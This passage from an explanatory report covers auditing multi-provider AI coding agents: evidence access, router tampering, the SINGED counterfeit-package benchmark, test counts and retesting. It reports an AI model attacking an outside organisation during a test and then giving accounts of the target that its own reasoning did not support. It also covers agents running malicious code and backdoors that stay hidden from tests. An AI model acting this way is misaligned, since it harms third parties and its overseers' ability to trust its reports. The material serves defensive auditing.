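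OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators said they had described all the important redactions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

Other audits have had different terms for access and publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single company document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An operator who relies on a published audit should therefore check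 what the auditors saw and what they had to leave out.

### What an operator could obtain

If the coding agent in the earlier example deleted a database, its operator would probably have much less evidence. The operator would have the harness's log of requests, answers and commands, if they had kept one, and at most a summary of the closed main model's reasoning. They would have no automatic access to the internal records of the router or the outside host, and no right to question either company's staff.

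Unlike Wijk and colleagues, the operator might still be able to run the model. They could then repeat the task without a suspicious web page, for example, and see whether the agent still deleted the database. They would lose this ability if the developer withdrew the model or changed it under the same name. An operator who ran an open-weight model in-house could keep the weights, the full reasoning and all the logs.

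Access would be much easier to negotiate before an incident than after one. A contract could require the router to name every company that handled a request, and each host to keep security records for a fixed period and cooperate with an investigation. A small customer may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, but it can still prefer suppliers that offer them.

### Auditing the coding agent

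The coding agent uses a closed main model, an open-weight fallback on an outside host, and a cheap model that reviews commands, all through one router. The table lists claims the operator might make about the agent and the evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | What stays unverified if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named model answered each request | A proof, an attestation or a rerun of the model | The host, and the developer of a closed model | Occasional substitution, since the operator's own identity tests can miss it |
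| Messages arrived unaltered | The provider's copy of each request and answer, or an attestation from the router | The provider and the router | Changes that look like ordinary model output |
| Data went only to approved companies | A list of the companies that handled each request, with their retention records | The router and the hosts | Copying by anyone who never uses a canary |
| Each combination resists attack | Attack tests in the operator's own harness | The operator | How the model behaves in tests that the provider blocks |
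| The reasoning supports the action | The full reasoning trace | The provider, or the operator if they run the model | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Nothing important has changed since the last test | Hashes of the weights, dated model names and notices of changes to filters | The developer and the host | Changes too small or rare to show up in repeated test prompts |

To check the second claim, the operator could compare two records, as Wijk and colleagues did. The operator would check 100 random tool calls from the agent's log against the provider's copy. If the router had altered 3% of calls, the sample would include at least one altered call about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If it had altered only one call in 10,000, the sample would contain no altered calls 99% of the time. The operator should therefore compare every command that could affect production systems or secrets.

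This comparison works only if the operator gets the provider's records directly, because a dishonest router could alter those too. The provider must also have kept the answers, which conflicts with a promise of zero data retention. It could instead keep only a hash of each answer, which could show whether the answer had changed without storing its text.

The operator can't support the fourth claim with published safety scores for the model alone. Many of these scores come from asking a model how it would behave in a short imaginary scenario. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that an agent receives longer and messier inputs than these scenarios, can take many more actions and has to respond to their results. A model might answer that it wouldn't misuse a password, then fail to recognise the same situation when the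 relevant facts are spread across emails and files. They call their evidence preliminary, but the differences between harnesses described earlier also suggest that a model's answers are a poor substitute for testing the agent.

The provider's safety filters can interfere with attack tests. Wijk and colleagues encountered OpenAI's cybersecurity filters until the company gave them access without those filters. An operator without such access should count blocked tests separately from those in which the model resisted the attack. Otherwise, a good result may be due mostly to the main model's filter, which the fallback model may not have.

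A developer can do much more to check the fifth claim than its customers can. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Anthropic examined the reasoning of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had attacked an outside organisation during a test. Only 1% of the model's blocks of reasoning included the possibility that its target might be an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it always said that the target was part of the exercise. An operator could ask a model similar questions, but without the full reasoning they would have little evidence that the answers reflected why the agent had acted.

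An outside auditor could also leak the agent's data. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers used a flaw in a researcher's software for managing agents to steal a key to METR's account for public models. METR believes that they didn't access sensitive data. The coding agent's logs may contain source code and passwords, so its operator could replace any exposed passwords before the audit and ask the auditor to work on the company's own machines.

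### Why correct results don't show that an agent acted safely

A coding agent can write a program that produces the right result and also steals data. The easiest test, checking whether the code works, would not detect the theft. In one case, someone copied OpenAI's tool for removing personal information from text and published a version on Hugging Face that loaded malware.

*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. Each agent was given an ordinary task, such as redacting a document or transcribing speech, and chose among three similarly named programs. All three produced the correct result, but one, the counterfeit, also did something forbidden, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. The agent could inspect the code before running it, and neither the task nor the programs contained malicious instructions.

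Across 1,500 trials with 20 models, the agents completed 1,412 tasks and ran the counterfeit 167 times. All 167 runs produced correct results, so an auditor who looked only at the results would have approved them. Examining the results more carefully wouldn't help, because the counterfeit's output is identical to the others'. Xu and colleagues show that if safe and unsafe runs are equally common, no test based only on the output can tell them apart more than half the time.

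Agents ran the counterfeit far more often when it was first in the list (162 of 500 trials) than when it was second or third (5 of 1,000). In a smaller experiment, every failure happened after the agent had inspected only one program. Telling agents to compare all three reduced failures from 27 in 60 trials to none when the harmful code was easy to find. When the harmful code could also be in a file that the program imported, the same instruction reduced failures from 34 in 216 trials to 9.

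Some models did well only because they had a safe choice. Kimi K3 never ran the counterfeit in 75 trials with three programs, but it ran it in 14 of 25 trials when no other program was available. The seven models with perfect records in the main test ran the counterfeit in 31% of single-program trials (55 of 175). The single-program test is harsh, since nothing in the task suggested checking for security problems. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug may not mention security either, and for an unusual task the agent may find only one suitable package.

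An audit therefore needs a record of what ran as well as what it produced. For the coding agent, this would include the hash of each package, the files it read or changed, the programs it started and its network connections.

### How many tests are enough

The formula used earlier for testing routers also works for attack tests. If the tests are independent and none of n attacks succeeds, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce no successes in n tests less than 5% of the time. With 300 tests and no successes, the upper limit is about 1%. One success in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

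Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high. If outsiders attacked 100 of the agent's sessions, the chance of at least one attack succeeding would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The 300 tests also cover only one combination of model, harness and channel. Suppose the coding agent's company uses two versions of the harness, and attackers can reach the agent through tool outputs, tool descriptions and emails. With three models, there are 18 combinations, which would take 5,400 tests:

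3 models × 2 harness versions × 3 channels × 300 tests = 5,400.

Testing many combinations also gives the operator more chances to be wrong. If all 18 combinations had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one would pass 300 tests without a failure. To keep this risk below 5%, the operator would need 586 tests for each combination, or about 10,500 in total.

Pooling the results would hide a weak combination. With no failures in 5,400 tests, the average failure rate is probably below 0.06%, but the rate for one combination could still be close to 1%. An attacker may also be able to choose that combination by triggering a fallback. The operator should therefore judge the agent by its weakest combination.

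An operator could save money by starting with 30 tests of each combination, or 540 in total. If a combination fails 10% of the time, 30 tests would show at least one failure about 96% of the time, so the operator could drop the worst combinations before paying for more tests. If the fallback model runs for only a few minutes a month, restricting it may make more sense than testing it thoroughly. For instance, the harness could let it read files but not run commands.

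### When clean tests are misleading

The formula for the number of tests assumes that each test gives new information. Running ten attacks 30 times each produces 300 results, but these are little evidence of whether an eleventh attack would work. If all ten attacks fail, as many as 26% of similar attacks could still succeed.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble normal use, and conditional attacks break this assumption. The router that waited for 50 requests and the backdoor tied to a future date would pass any number of tests that didn't meet their conditions.

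Test results can mislead even when no attacker is hiding from the tests. Kimi K3 had no failures in 75 trials, which would normally support a failure rate below 4%, but its failure rate was 56% when the agent had no safe alternative. The first result was valid only for tasks with a safe alternative.

An operator can make tests more representative by copying real tasks from the agent's logs, using the normal account and settings, and spreading the tests over time. Some sessions should be long and start with notes already in memory. Ling and colleagues found that existing benchmarks contain too few tasks that are long, that use stored memory, or that depend on how a company uses its agent, so the operator may have to write these tests. Representative tests still won't reveal a trigger the attacker hasn't used yet, which is a good reason to limit the agent's permissions even after it passes.

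### When to test again

An old result can overstate or understate how often a new version of a model will fail. When Xu and colleagues told agents to compare all three programs, MiniMax M2.5 still failed in 17 of 18 trials, but its successor, M3, failed in none. Earlier experiments showed that other model changes can undo a defence. The table lists reasonable minimum checks after the changes an operator is most likely to make or encounter.

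| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new main, fallback or reviewing model, or a new version of one | All attack tests that involve the model, and the tests of any monitor that reads its reasoning |
| A new compressed copy or adapter | The comparison with the developer's weights, and the attack tests |
| A new host for the same model | Identity tests and canaries, with a smaller set of attack tests because the host's settings may differ |
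| A new router, or a new owner of the current one | Canaries and the comparison of the agent's log with the provider's records |
| A new system prompt, tool, permission or memory system | The relevant attack tests on every model that uses it |
| A change to a provider's safety filter | Tests of requests that the filter might block, including what happens when another model takes over |
| An unexplained change in answers to saved prompts | The same tests as for a new model |

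Switching back to a model that passed its tests last month may be unsafe, because the agent may have stored malicious notes since then. Before switching, the operator should test the old model with the agent's current memory. The operator should also repeat the identity tests and canaries on a schedule, and test every fallback model before the agent needs it.

### What standards and laws cover

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, has published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. These include hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and supply chain weaknesses. The list can help an operator decide which attacks to test, but it can't show how often those attacks succeed against a particular agent.

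NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, began an initiative on AI agent standards in 2026. The initiative covers security and ways to identify agents. Better identification could help an investigator establish which agent deleted a database, but the investigator would still need other evidence of which model requested the deletion.

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the components in an AI system, such as its models, datasets and software. It is most useful for open-weight models the operator runs, because the operator can compare each file with the hash in the list. For a closed model, the operator can usually list only the name and version the provider gives. In both cases, the list records what the operator meant to use, so it can't prove which model answered a particular request.

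The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems, including the model's acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, and training data. This documentation helps a company understand a model before using it, but it doesn't record what happened to each request. The Act exempts many open-source models from this requirement unless they pose systemic risks. The coding agent's operator might therefore get the least documentation for the open-weight fallback, although they could examine its weights directly.

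Illinois SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers. Such audits could give customers more reason to trust what a developer says about its own models and safeguards. But the coding agent depends on a host, a router and at least two developers, and an audit of one developer would not cover the other companies or the operator's harness.

The operator is mainly responsible for testing the assembled agent, because it chose the models, set the permissions and decided whether to use auto-approve mode. Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds an AI system and puts it into use under its own name is normally the system's provider, even if another company supplies the model. The other companies involved are still at fault if their router rewrites commands or their hosting service leaks prompts.

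It may be hard to prove who caused an incident. SC Media quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer, as saying that prosecutors must investigate if the victim of an AI agent's attack files a criminal complaint. He was talking about AI companies, but an operator could be investigated too. If an agent attacked someone because a router had changed its command, the operator's log would show only the altered command. The operator would need the provider's copy of the model's output to prove that the model had written something else.
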